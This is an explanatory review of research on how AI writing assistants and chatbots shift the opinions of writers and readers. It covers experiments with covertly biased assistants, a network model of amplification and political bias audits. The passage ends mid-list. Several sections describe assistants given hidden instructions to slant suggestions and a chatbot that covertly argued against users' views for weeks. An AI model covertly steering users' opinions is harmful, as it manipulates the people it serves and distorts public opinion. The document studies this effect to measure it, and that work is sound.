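Petitions and posts show what people publish, which isn't always what they think. Suppose an AI moves a writer's text 8 points towards gun control and the writer's own view 3 points the same way. The other 5 points are a gap between the text and the writer's view, which disappears once the writer works without the AI. The 3-point change in the writer's view may affect later posts, conversations and votes.

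Asking writers whether the final text reflects their opinion can't show whether the AI changed that opinion, because someone whose view has changed will judge the text by the new view. When writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues said that the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than the one they had written themselves, some may have been describing an opinion that the AI had just changed.

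### Designing the experiment

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign people to write about an issue with or without AI and then ask for their opinion. The group without AI has to write too, since explaining a view can itself change it. The table lists some useful additions.

| Addition | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A survey of opinions weeks before the writing | The groups may have differed from the start |
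| Survey questions on unrelated topics | Participants may guess which answer interests the researchers |
| A group that reads the AI's arguments as static text | The arguments alone may explain the change |
| A second survey weeks later | The change may fade within days |

Suppose opinions on a five-point scale average 3.0 in the group without AI, 3.2 among people who read a list of the AI's arguments, and 3.5 among people who wrote with the AI. The arguments then account for 0.2 of the shift, and writing with the AI adds 0.3. This assumes that the readers and the writers see the same arguments equally often. A list presents them all at once, while the AI offers them one at a time, just when the writer is looking for something to say.

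A delayed survey needs a larger sample because some of the effect will probably have faded. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 390 people per group. If only 60% of the shift remains after a few weeks, detecting it takes about 1,090 per group, not counting those who drop out. Adjusting for answers to an earlier survey reduces these numbers by nearly two-thirds if the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8.

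### An assistant with opinions about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first experiment of this kind in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favor social media in one group and oppose it in the other.

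When a participant argued strongly against the assistant's assigned side, GPT-3 tended to switch to the participant's view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With this addition, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the assigned side, as did 62% of its endings for sentences the participant had started.

A separate group of 500 judges labelled the sentences in the finished posts. Using either assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported that assistant's side. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good), each assistant shifted the average by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of the effect.

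Writers' opinions shifted less than their texts did. In the survey afterwards, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. When asked about the study's purpose, about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. To produce an overall shift of 0.2 standard deviations on their own, they would have had to move by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly far. But others may have guessed the purpose without saying so.

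Only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. These figures are less reliable than the main results because they depend on people's memory of their original opinions. Jakesch and colleagues asked about those opinions only at the end, to avoid committing people to a position, and by then the assistant had slightly changed how people remembered them.

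### Five more topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues fixed this weakness and added several of the comparisons above in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. They published the results in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure.

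In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. The final survey included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

On a scale from 1 to 5, opinions in the group with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than in the group that wrote unaided. That is nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the static list, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the whole shift.

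The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, this group was more opposed to testing than average before they started, so self-selection would probably have hidden the shift rather than created it.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-4 as they wrote, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Their opinions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the opinions of people who wrote unaided did not move.

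Some participants were also warned about the assistant's bias before writing, and others were told about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had used an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The failure of the warnings is modest evidence that participants weren't simply trying to please the researchers. A warning reveals much of the study's purpose, so it should have changed the behaviour of anyone who was trying to do that.

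### Suggestions that come before the writer's own ideas

Bhat and colleagues studied the writing process to learn how a suggestion can change the mind of someone who rejects it. They had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each step.

Classic theories of writing assume that people begin by searching their memory for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion often appeared while the writer was still searching. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant recalled. "I'm reading the sentence." Writers then checked whether they agreed with the suggestion. If they broadly did, they usually kept it and added examples from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Most participants felt in control throughout because they could always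 delete the AI's words.

Even suggestions that participants disagreed with influenced what they wrote about. Two participants argued against unwelcome suggestions, so their subject still came from the assistant. Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant.

The researchers then analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them by people without an assistant. The logs came from the 2023 experiment on social media, so they show how its effects may have arisen but don't independently confirm them. When people had an assistant, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, multiplied the odds of that topic appearing in their essay by about 4, and the odds of it appearing in the words they typed themselves by 1.65. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner,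 apparently because they spent so long reading suggestions.

Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continues whatever the writer has already typed. Someone who starts writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

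Writers' opinions may change less if they use AI only to edit a finished draft, since they have already worked out what to say. Mor Naaman, a co-author of all three studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The experiments tested assistants that make suggestions while people write, so they don't measure how much this habit helps.

### How long a change lasts

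Both sets of experiments measured opinions in the same session as the writing or soon after it. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift, which differ in how long they imply it would last. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from their own text, or the arguments for one side may be fresher in their minds. In the last case, the effect would probably fade quickly.

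The best available evidence on duration comes from chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The favourable chatbot shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original. (With standard errors of about 0.04 on both figures, the true share could be much higher or lower.)

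If the effect fades at a constant rate, losing 40% in three weeks means losing half in about four. When people use the tool every week, each new effect therefore begins before the last has worn off. If the weekly effects also simply add up, the total would level off at about 6.4 times the effect of one week.

Velez and colleagues found no such build-up in their main experiment. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and, for eight weeks, had it argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The total shift was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The estimated shift was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the week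 before it. This pattern fits an effect that fades within days, but people chose their own conversations, so other differences between them could also explain it.

### From a strong bias to a weak one

Researchers deliberately biased the writing assistants in these experiments. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias because they wanted to learn how language models could affect opinions, not how ordinary products do. To say anything about a deployed model, a researcher needs a dose-response curve, which shows how much opinions change at each level of bias in the suggestions.

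We can measure the dose on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every suggested sentence supports one side, −1 means that every sentence supports the other, and 0 means that the two sides balance. The assistants in the 2023 study score at least 0.8 for complete sentences, since 86% supported the intended side and at most 6% opposed it. They shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. This gives one point on the dose-response curve, and if a balanced assistant has no effect, a dose of zero gives another.

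Many curves pass through two points. The table shows what three of them predict for a deployed model with a bias of 0.1.

| Shape of the curve | Shift at a bias of 0.8 | Shift at a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Steep at first, then flatter (square root) | 0.20 | 0.071 |
| Flat at first, then steeper (square) | 0.20 | 0.003 |

The highest prediction is more than 20 times the lowest, and each curve shape is plausible. The curve could flatten at high doses if writers notice a strong bias and resist it. It could be flat at low doses if a writer's own ideas easily outweigh an occasional slanted suggestion.

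An experiment could find the shape by randomly assigning writers to assistants with biases of, say, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. To produce a bias of 0.2, the software could draw 60% of its suggestions from a model that argues for the proposition and 40% from one that argues against it. Coders would check the stance of the suggestions that people actually saw. The researcher would then fit

change in opinion = β × bias + γ × bias²

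where β is the slope for small biases and γ shows whether the curve bends. The bias in this equation should be the one the researcher assigned, not the number of suggestions each person accepted. People who already agree with the assistant accept more of them, which would make the dose look more powerful than it is.

The dose should also describe the suggestions rather than the finished text. If people can change their minds without accepting a single suggested word, the final text doesn't capture everything that influenced them. In the 2023 study, opinions moved about 0.4 standard deviations for every standard deviation of movement in the text, but that ratio may not hold for the text shifts that other studies have measured in ordinary models.

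Even a well-measured curve would not transfer directly to a deployed model:

- **The bias may depend on the writer.** GPT-3 followed participants who argued strongly until the researchers stopped it from doing so. An ordinary assistant may therefore have little bias for people with firm views and more for people who are undecided.
- **A mild slant is not a mixture of strong ones.** A deployed model may use slightly warmer language in every suggestion, whereas the experimental assistant would alternate between outright support and opposition. Both could score 0.2 and still have different effects.
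- **Repeated use may not add up.** A product delivers small doses over months, and an experiment usually delivers one large dose in a few minutes.

In the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, such an extrapolation overestimates the effect. Some participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which shifted their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The chatbot wrote about 212 words on the subject in that conversation, compared with 54 in a typical covert one. If the effect were proportional to the number of words, one covert conversation would shift opinions by about 0.09 standard deviations. The estimated shift among people who had at least one covert conversation was 0.068, even though some had several.

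People whose earlier conversations gave the most chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose conversations gave the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A brief remark made while discussing something else may persuade less, word for word, than an argument that someone has chosen to discuss.

### Tests with ordinary models

Testing a deployed model directly would make the extrapolation unnecessary, but the closest large experiment again used conversation. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals with models that had not been told to persuade them, while a control group discussed travel.

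Opinions still shifted more than in the control group, but less than in studies where models were told to persuade. About 44% of people who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. These averages don't account for the direction of the change, so they include the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice and provide little evidence about whether the models favoured one side.

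A change of opinion isn't necessarily a distortion. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average changes with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced material and discuss it in small groups. The two were positively correlated, so part of the models' influence may resemble what people would conclude after careful discussion. Unlike the conversations with AI, however, the deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on average.

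Existing experiments on writing with ordinary models don't establish whether writers' own opinions change. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, heavy users of an unmodified GPT-4o-mini wrote more neutral essays, but the questionnaires were about AI and creativity, not the essay topic. We therefore can't tell whether those writers had become less certain that money brings happiness or had only written a less certain essay.

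The procedure of Röttger and colleagues could easily be adapted to measure how much writers' opinions change and whether the change lasts. Writers would rate their agreement with each proposition again after the writing task and a month later, and an added group would revise without AI.

The main obstacle is sample size: if the straight line in the table is right, detecting a shift of 0.025 standard deviations would take about 25,000 people per group, or about 9,000 with a good earlier survey. That is too many for most academic budgets, but not for a company that runs a 1% holdout among a million users and could send both groups the same short survey.

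## Estimating the effect on readers and public opinion

Most people who see an AI-edited post didn't write it. To estimate how such posts affect public opinion, a researcher needs to know how far the AI shifts the opinions in the posts people read, and how far those posts shift readers' own opinions. The researcher can calculate the first with simple arithmetic, but the second depends on how people influence one another, which researchers have measured much less.

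### The share of texts that AI edits

The starting point is

shift in published opinion = share of texts edited × average shift per edited text

If an AI edits 60% of the texts on an issue and shifts them by an average of +0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average published opinion shifts by +0.024.

The share of texts edited is hard to estimate, even for a single platform. The detector that Wu and colleagues used on LinkedIn sorts posts into four classes, from human-written to AI-generated. It classed 23.2% of posts from 2025–26 as AI-generated, but it also classed 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT that way. Correcting for these false positives leaves about 18%, assuming the detector misses no AI-generated posts.

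The human-written class suggests that many more posts had at least some AI help. It contained 41.9% of the old posts but only 15.3% of the new ones. If unaided posts still land in that class 41.9% of the time and assisted posts never do, then only 15.3/41.9, or 37%, of the new posts are unaided, and the other 63% had help. (This assumes that people's own writing hasn't changed, which is doubtful if they have picked up AI phrasing.)

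With a shift of 0.04 per edited text, those two shares imply a shift of 0.007 to 0.025 in published opinion. The upper figure is probably too high, because light edits shift stance less. Both shares also cover writing on all subjects, and heavy AI users write less about politics.

An estimate of the effect on readers should weight each text by how many people read it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, those with the most links from other well-linked sites, and 27.5% on the least central. If people mostly read central sites, the AI share of what they read is well below 24%. On LinkedIn, by contrast, an author's posts got slightly more engagement when their AI scores were higher, with about 1.5% more reactions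 and comments for each 0.1 increase in the score.

### Errors that everyone shares

Readers who judge public opinion from posts face the same problem as a survey with biased interviewers, because averaging largely cancels independent errors but not shared ones. If 25 writers each misstate their own view by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of their posts is typically off by 10/√25 = 2 points. If one AI has also moved every post 4 points in favour, the average shifts by the full 4 points.

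Forecasting research shows that asking the same model repeatedly adds little information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. By the design effect formula, ten such agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

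Using models from different companies may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. These were forecasting errors, and errors in editing opinions could be less alike. But the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested tended to shift stance in the same direction.

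Each model's shift can be split into a part that all models share and a part specific to that model. Suppose the shared part is 3 points and the model-specific parts have a standard deviation of 2 points. If four models divide the users equally, the model-specific parts partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the overall shift falls from 2 points to 1, but the shared 3 points remain. More competition between providers therefore reduces the effect of one company's own bias on public opinion, but not the effect of a bias that the whole industry shares.

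### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026 Röttger and colleagues ran two experiments on how readers respond to AI-assisted paragraphs, using material from their main study. They took pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had worked from the writer's bullet points, and dropped those in which the writer preferred their own version. From the rest they chose the 200 pairs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, averaged over 20 scales, and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

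The first experiment measured trust with money. Each of 802 readers played four rounds, with a different paragraph each time. They received 20p and decided how much to give to the paragraph's author, who would supposedly get three times that amount and choose how much to return. The researchers actually returned a fixed 1.5 times the amount given. In the second experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Each reader did this for five propositions, one of which was paired with an off-topic text as a control.

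| Advantage of AI-assisted over unaided paragraphs | All pairs | Least changed | Most changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money given to the author (out of 20p) | +1.56p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Extra movement towards the paragraph's position (out of 100) | +1.41 | not significant | +2.87 |

Although readers were assigned paragraphs at random, the amount of change was not random. The main study found that AI changes impressions most when the writer's own paragraph is weak, so the large advantage in the last column may reflect poor originals as much as the AI's versions. Comparing the AI versions in the two sets with each other would help separate these explanations. The 20 scales also include qualities such as informativeness, so the "most changed" paragraphs are not necessarily those whose stance the AI changed most.

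In a smaller experiment, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had 214 people rate six real posts and 48 AI-altered versions of them. On average, the alterations made no detectable difference to how trustworthy readers found the posts, though more detailed prompts raised the ratings. This fits the pattern in the table, since the posts were often already polished and left the AI less to improve.

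AI made paragraphs more persuasive in whichever direction they already argued, so the effect doesn't favour either side by itself. It could still move public opinion if one side used AI more. Suppose readers see equal numbers of paragraphs from supporters and opponents, and AI assists 60% of the supporters' paragraphs and 30% of the opponents'. The net effect is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) × 1.41, or about 0.2 points towards the supporters' side for each paragraph read, even if the AI preserves every writer's stance.

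### A network model

These experiments measure one reader's response to one text. On a social network, readers go on to write posts of their own, which the AI may edit again. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this process by extending the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990. In that model, people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions around them. The extended version is

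xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ(t)

where

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and xᵢ(0) is their original opinion
- λᵢ (lambda) is the person's stubbornness, the weight they keep on their original opinion
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and the shares add up to 1
- yⱼ(t) is the opinion that others perceive in person j's posts. Without AI it equals xⱼ(t), and with AI it is the edited version, f(xⱼ(t)).

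A person with an original opinion of 0.4 and a stubbornness of 0.3 pays equal attention to two friends, whose opinions are 0.5 and 0.6. Without AI, the person's next opinion is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.505. If an AI edits the friends' posts along the straight line described earlier, with m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, the friends appear to hold opinions of 0.54 and 0.62, and the person's next opinion is 0.526.

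Putting the straight line into the update rule splits the social influence in two:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)m Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ)(1 − m)ν

In the example, the weights are 0.30 for the person's original opinion, 0.56 for the friends' real opinions and 0.14 for ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone listens to and who never changes their mind.

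The earlier paper *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023) also gives the AI a constant opinion but treats it as a separate source that people consult. It builds on a model in which people listen only to opinions close to their own, so someone who disagrees strongly with the AI can ignore it. The AI's influence is much harder to avoid when it edits friends' posts.

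### Amplification

Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits every post, and each person has as much influence on others in total as others have on them. The long-run shift in average opinion is then the one-off shift, meaning the average effect of editing everyone's original opinion once, multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, this is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 1.6. A one-off shift of 0.04 becomes a long-run shift of about 0.064 in people's own opinions.

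After the first round of reading, readers' opinions have moved by 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028, because they give 70% of the weight to what they read. They then write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI edits again. Each further round adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 times as much as the round before, so the additions are 0.028, 0.016, 0.009 and so on, which sum to 0.028 / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.064.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Strong edits (m = 0.5) | Moderate edits (m = 0.8) | Light edits (m = 0.95) |
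|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 3.21 | 6.21 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.59 | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

If people keep at least half the weight on their original opinion, the network shrinks the shift instead of amplifying it. Light edits have the largest multipliers but cause the smallest total shift because their initial shift is so small. If ν is 0.2 above the average opinion and λ is 0.3, light edits produce a long-run shift of 0.02 and strong edits produce one of 0.11.

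Amplification also causes studies that compare drafts with final texts to underestimate the AI's effect, because the drafts no longer show what people would have written without the AI. In the example with moderate edits, people's own opinions eventually move 0.064 closer to ν, which leaves a gap of 0.136. The AI then moves each new draft by only 0.2 × 0.136 = 0.027. A researcher who measured the shift at that point would report 0.027, although published opinion would be 0.064 + 0.027 = 0.091 higher than without the AI.

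### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the model on parts of three real social networks. The Twitter network has about 81,000 users and 1.8 million links, the Facebook network about 4,000 users and 88,000 links, and the Google Plus network about 108,000 users and 13.7 million links. They used the curves estimated from gemma-3-12b-it's edits instead of a straight line. They chose a fraction of users whose posts were all edited and left the other users' posts unedited. They ran each simulation 20 times, for 100 steps each time.

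Users started out broadly in favour (around 0.75) or against (around 0.25). In one set of simulations on abortion, 40% began in favour and the average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, average opinion remained against abortion, but it became more favourable as the share of AI users rose, in line with the model's bias on that topic. Across topics, larger biases in the edits tended to go with larger long-run shifts in the same direction, and the other two networks gave similar results.

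The researchers then varied users' stubbornness and the initial split of opinion, comparing networks where 60% of users used AI with networks where none did. On the Twitter network, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The shift itself grew as users became less stubborn. It was largest when the two sides were almost equal in number and the AI favoured the slightly smaller one.

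A long-run shift 8.9 times the one-off shift can still be small if the one-off shift is very small. Suppose half the users start at 0.25 and half at 0.75, and the AI leaves posts at those values unchanged but raises a post at 0.5 to 0.6. The one-off shift is zero. As people influence one another, some drift towards the middle, where the AI starts to raise their posts. The ratio is then infinite, however small the long-run shift is. With straight-line edits, a ratio of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less.

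The curves are also hardest to interpret in the middle of the scale. In the simulation, 0.5 represents a person with a moderate opinion, but in the data behind the curves it represents a text that the classifiers couldn't assign to a side, and its writer may have had a strong opinion. How the AI edits an ambiguous tweet may therefore be a poor guide to how it would edit a moderate one.

### Testing the assumptions

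The model needs several assumptions, most of which researchers could check.

| Assumption | How to check it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stubbornness is fixed, and low enough for amplification | Randomly vary what users read and survey them repeatedly | Whether the long-run shift exceeds the one-off shift |
| Readers take edited posts at face value | Tell a random group about the AI's bias | The size of the shift |
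| The AI edits every post (in the formula) | Use the platform's logs, weighted by views | The size of the shift |
| Nobody argues back | Compare replies in communities with and without the AI | Whether the shift lasts |

The stubbornness value of 0.3 was chosen for the simulations, not measured in social media users. The original Friedkin–Johnsen model has experimental support, but Proskurnikov and Tempo's *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes it as validated for small and medium-size groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a stronger claim, that no other such model has been through a sustained series of experiments with people, but Friedkin is a co-author of that claim. Anyone who borrows a value from this literature should check the notation, because the tutorial uses λ for openness to influence. A λ of 0.3 there corresponds to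 a stubbornness of 0.7 here and a multiplier of about 0.4.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version in which people become less stubborn when the posts they see differ from their original opinion, and use AI less when their opinions are strong. Average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when people reduced their AI use more readily, and moved less when their stubbornness fell more readily. Both results are the opposite of what the simple formula suggests, so the formula can't be relied on once people's behaviour changes.

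Readers can't discount an AI edit they don't notice. In the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, readers identified AI-altered posts with 49% accuracy, about as well as guessing, and assumed a human author when unsure. Telling readers that AI was involved may not make them discount its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policy, which moved their views by 9.74 points on average. Labelling the author as an AI did not significantly change this effect.

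People resist more when they think the AI is against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them in a short message that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. If readers discounted every edit in the example above by 28%, the long-run shift would fall from 0.064 to 0.050, a drop of only 21%, because the network amplifies weaker edits more. Readers may discount edits less when the post carries a friend's name.

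If the system edits the posts of 60% of users, and those users are spread randomly through the network, the one-off shift across all posts is 0.024. The multiplier rises to about 1.8, so the long-run shift is about 0.044. But adoption among popular accounts matters more than adoption among accounts with few readers, and a simple count of users doesn't capture this.

The model leaves out angry replies and sources outside the network, both of which could reduce the shift. If everyone gave 10% of the weight to news coverage that stayed at the original average opinion, and took that weight from other users, the long-run shift would fall from 0.064 to 0.046. This has the same effect on the average as raising stubbornness from 0.3 to 0.4. Opponents could reduce the shift further by posting more in response to the change.

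There is little field evidence on whether AI biases spread through a population. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. After allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome, the crowd's forecasts did not detectably shift towards the models' forecasts. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably harder to sway than most people. Similarity between people's opinions and a model's also doesn't prove that the model influenced them. On questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the crowd's errors already resembled the models' errors across five subject areas (a correlation of 0.87), perhaps because the models had learned from human writing.

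A platform could test amplification directly by randomly assigning whole communities, rather than individual users, to have or not have the AI, and surveying their members for several months. If the standard deviation of average opinion across communities is 3 points, 100 communities in each arm would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.2 points. In the example with moderate edits, the model predicts that members' own opinions will shift by 2.8 points after the first round of reading and 6.4 points eventually. A shift that stayed near 2.8 points would be evidence against amplification, unless members were also reading many posts from communities in the other arm.

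## Comparing the estimates with existing bias audits

Most published figures on political bias in AI come from bias audits, which score a model's outputs on fixed prompts. Audits usually involve no real users, so they cost far less than an experiment with writers and readers. The table describes the main kinds of audit.

| Kind of audit | What goes in | What researchers score | What number comes out |
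|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Multiple-choice questions about politics | The option the model picks | A place on a political spectrum, or a similarity to groups of people |
| Writing requests | Requests to write about an issue | The stance of each text | The share of texts for, against or neutral |
| Slanted questions | Questions with different political slants | Signs of bias in each answer | A score from 0 to 1 |
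| Paired prompts | The same request from two opposing sides | Whether the model helps both sides equally | The percentage of even-handed pairs |
| Perceived slant | A model's answers on political topics | The slant that readers see | A rating for each party's supporters |

### Questionnaires

Early audits had models answer survey questions. Some researchers gave models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. Others used OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from large opinion surveys, to compare a model's answers with those of groups of people. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, OpinionQA's creators found in 2023 that models gave left-leaning answers and did not reflect the opinions of elderly people well.

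The answers also change with the format. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), cited in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), found that models often express different stances when they have to pick an option than when they can answer freely. Someone who wants a post polished doesn't give the AI a list of options, so the free answers are probably the better guide. But a model's free answer when asked for an opinion still doesn't show how it changes the opinions expressed in other people's writing.

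### Realistic writing requests

IssueBench uses real user requests. Paul Röttger led both this project and the writing experiment described earlier. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of chatbot conversations. About 32,100 concerned politics, and the researchers grouped these into 212 issues, from AI regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. About 8,700 of the political prompts asked for help with writing. Annotators replaced the subject of each with a blank and kept the original spelling and style, which produced 3,916 different templates.

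Each issue comes in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining the 212 issues, three forms and 3,916 templates gives about 2.49 million prompts. The researchers ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models available in November 2024, with five responses per prompt, so each model wrote about 3.2 million texts. Llama-3.1-70B then labelled the stance of every text.

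When the prompt was neutral, GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues, meaning that at least half its texts on the issue got the same label. On 111 issues, that label was for or against. Taking a side is desirable on some of these issues, because 25 of the 212 are crimes or hateful ideologies, but at least 86 of the 111 are neither. For example, the model consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

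Part of this lean may come from how the issues are worded. The contested issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most neutral include "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", which name a topic without taking a side, whereas "the reduction of carbon emissions" names one side's goal. A neutral template can't remove that difference, so the same test is worth running on "the cost of climate policy".

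The positive and negative prompts are closer to the situation of a user who already has an opinion. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently in favour when asked to on 167 issues (79%) and consistently against when asked to on 197 (93%). Most of this gap could come from the 25 issues that are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and racism, which the positive prompts ask the model to praise. If it failed to praise any of these and criticised all of them, its success rates on the other 187 issues would be 89% and 92%.

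The model's default stance still affected what it wrote on request. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable texts about an issue after a neutral prompt, the less often it wrote purely critical ones when asked to (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). On 77 issues, most of its texts in favour also mentioned an unrequested drawback. This resembles the pull towards a fixed point in the straight-line model of editing, though here the user's opinion is only a phrase in the prompt.

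Röttger and colleagues also compared the largest model from each of four families with American voters on 20 issues, using votes from the website iSideWith.com. For each issue, they scored the models and the voters by the share in favour minus the share against, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all but three issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

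The direction of that result is convincing for those 20 issues, but the distances are hard to interpret. A model that writes a mildly favourable essay every time scores +1, while an electorate scores +1 only if every voter agrees. This may be one reason the models looked more extreme than both parties' voters on half the issues. The website's voters are also volunteers, who may differ from other supporters of their party.

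The models had very similar distributions of stance. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the largest average difference between any two models was 0.02. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable or more neutral than the others. Audits are well suited to showing a lean that models share.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged conservative version says that the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

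- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

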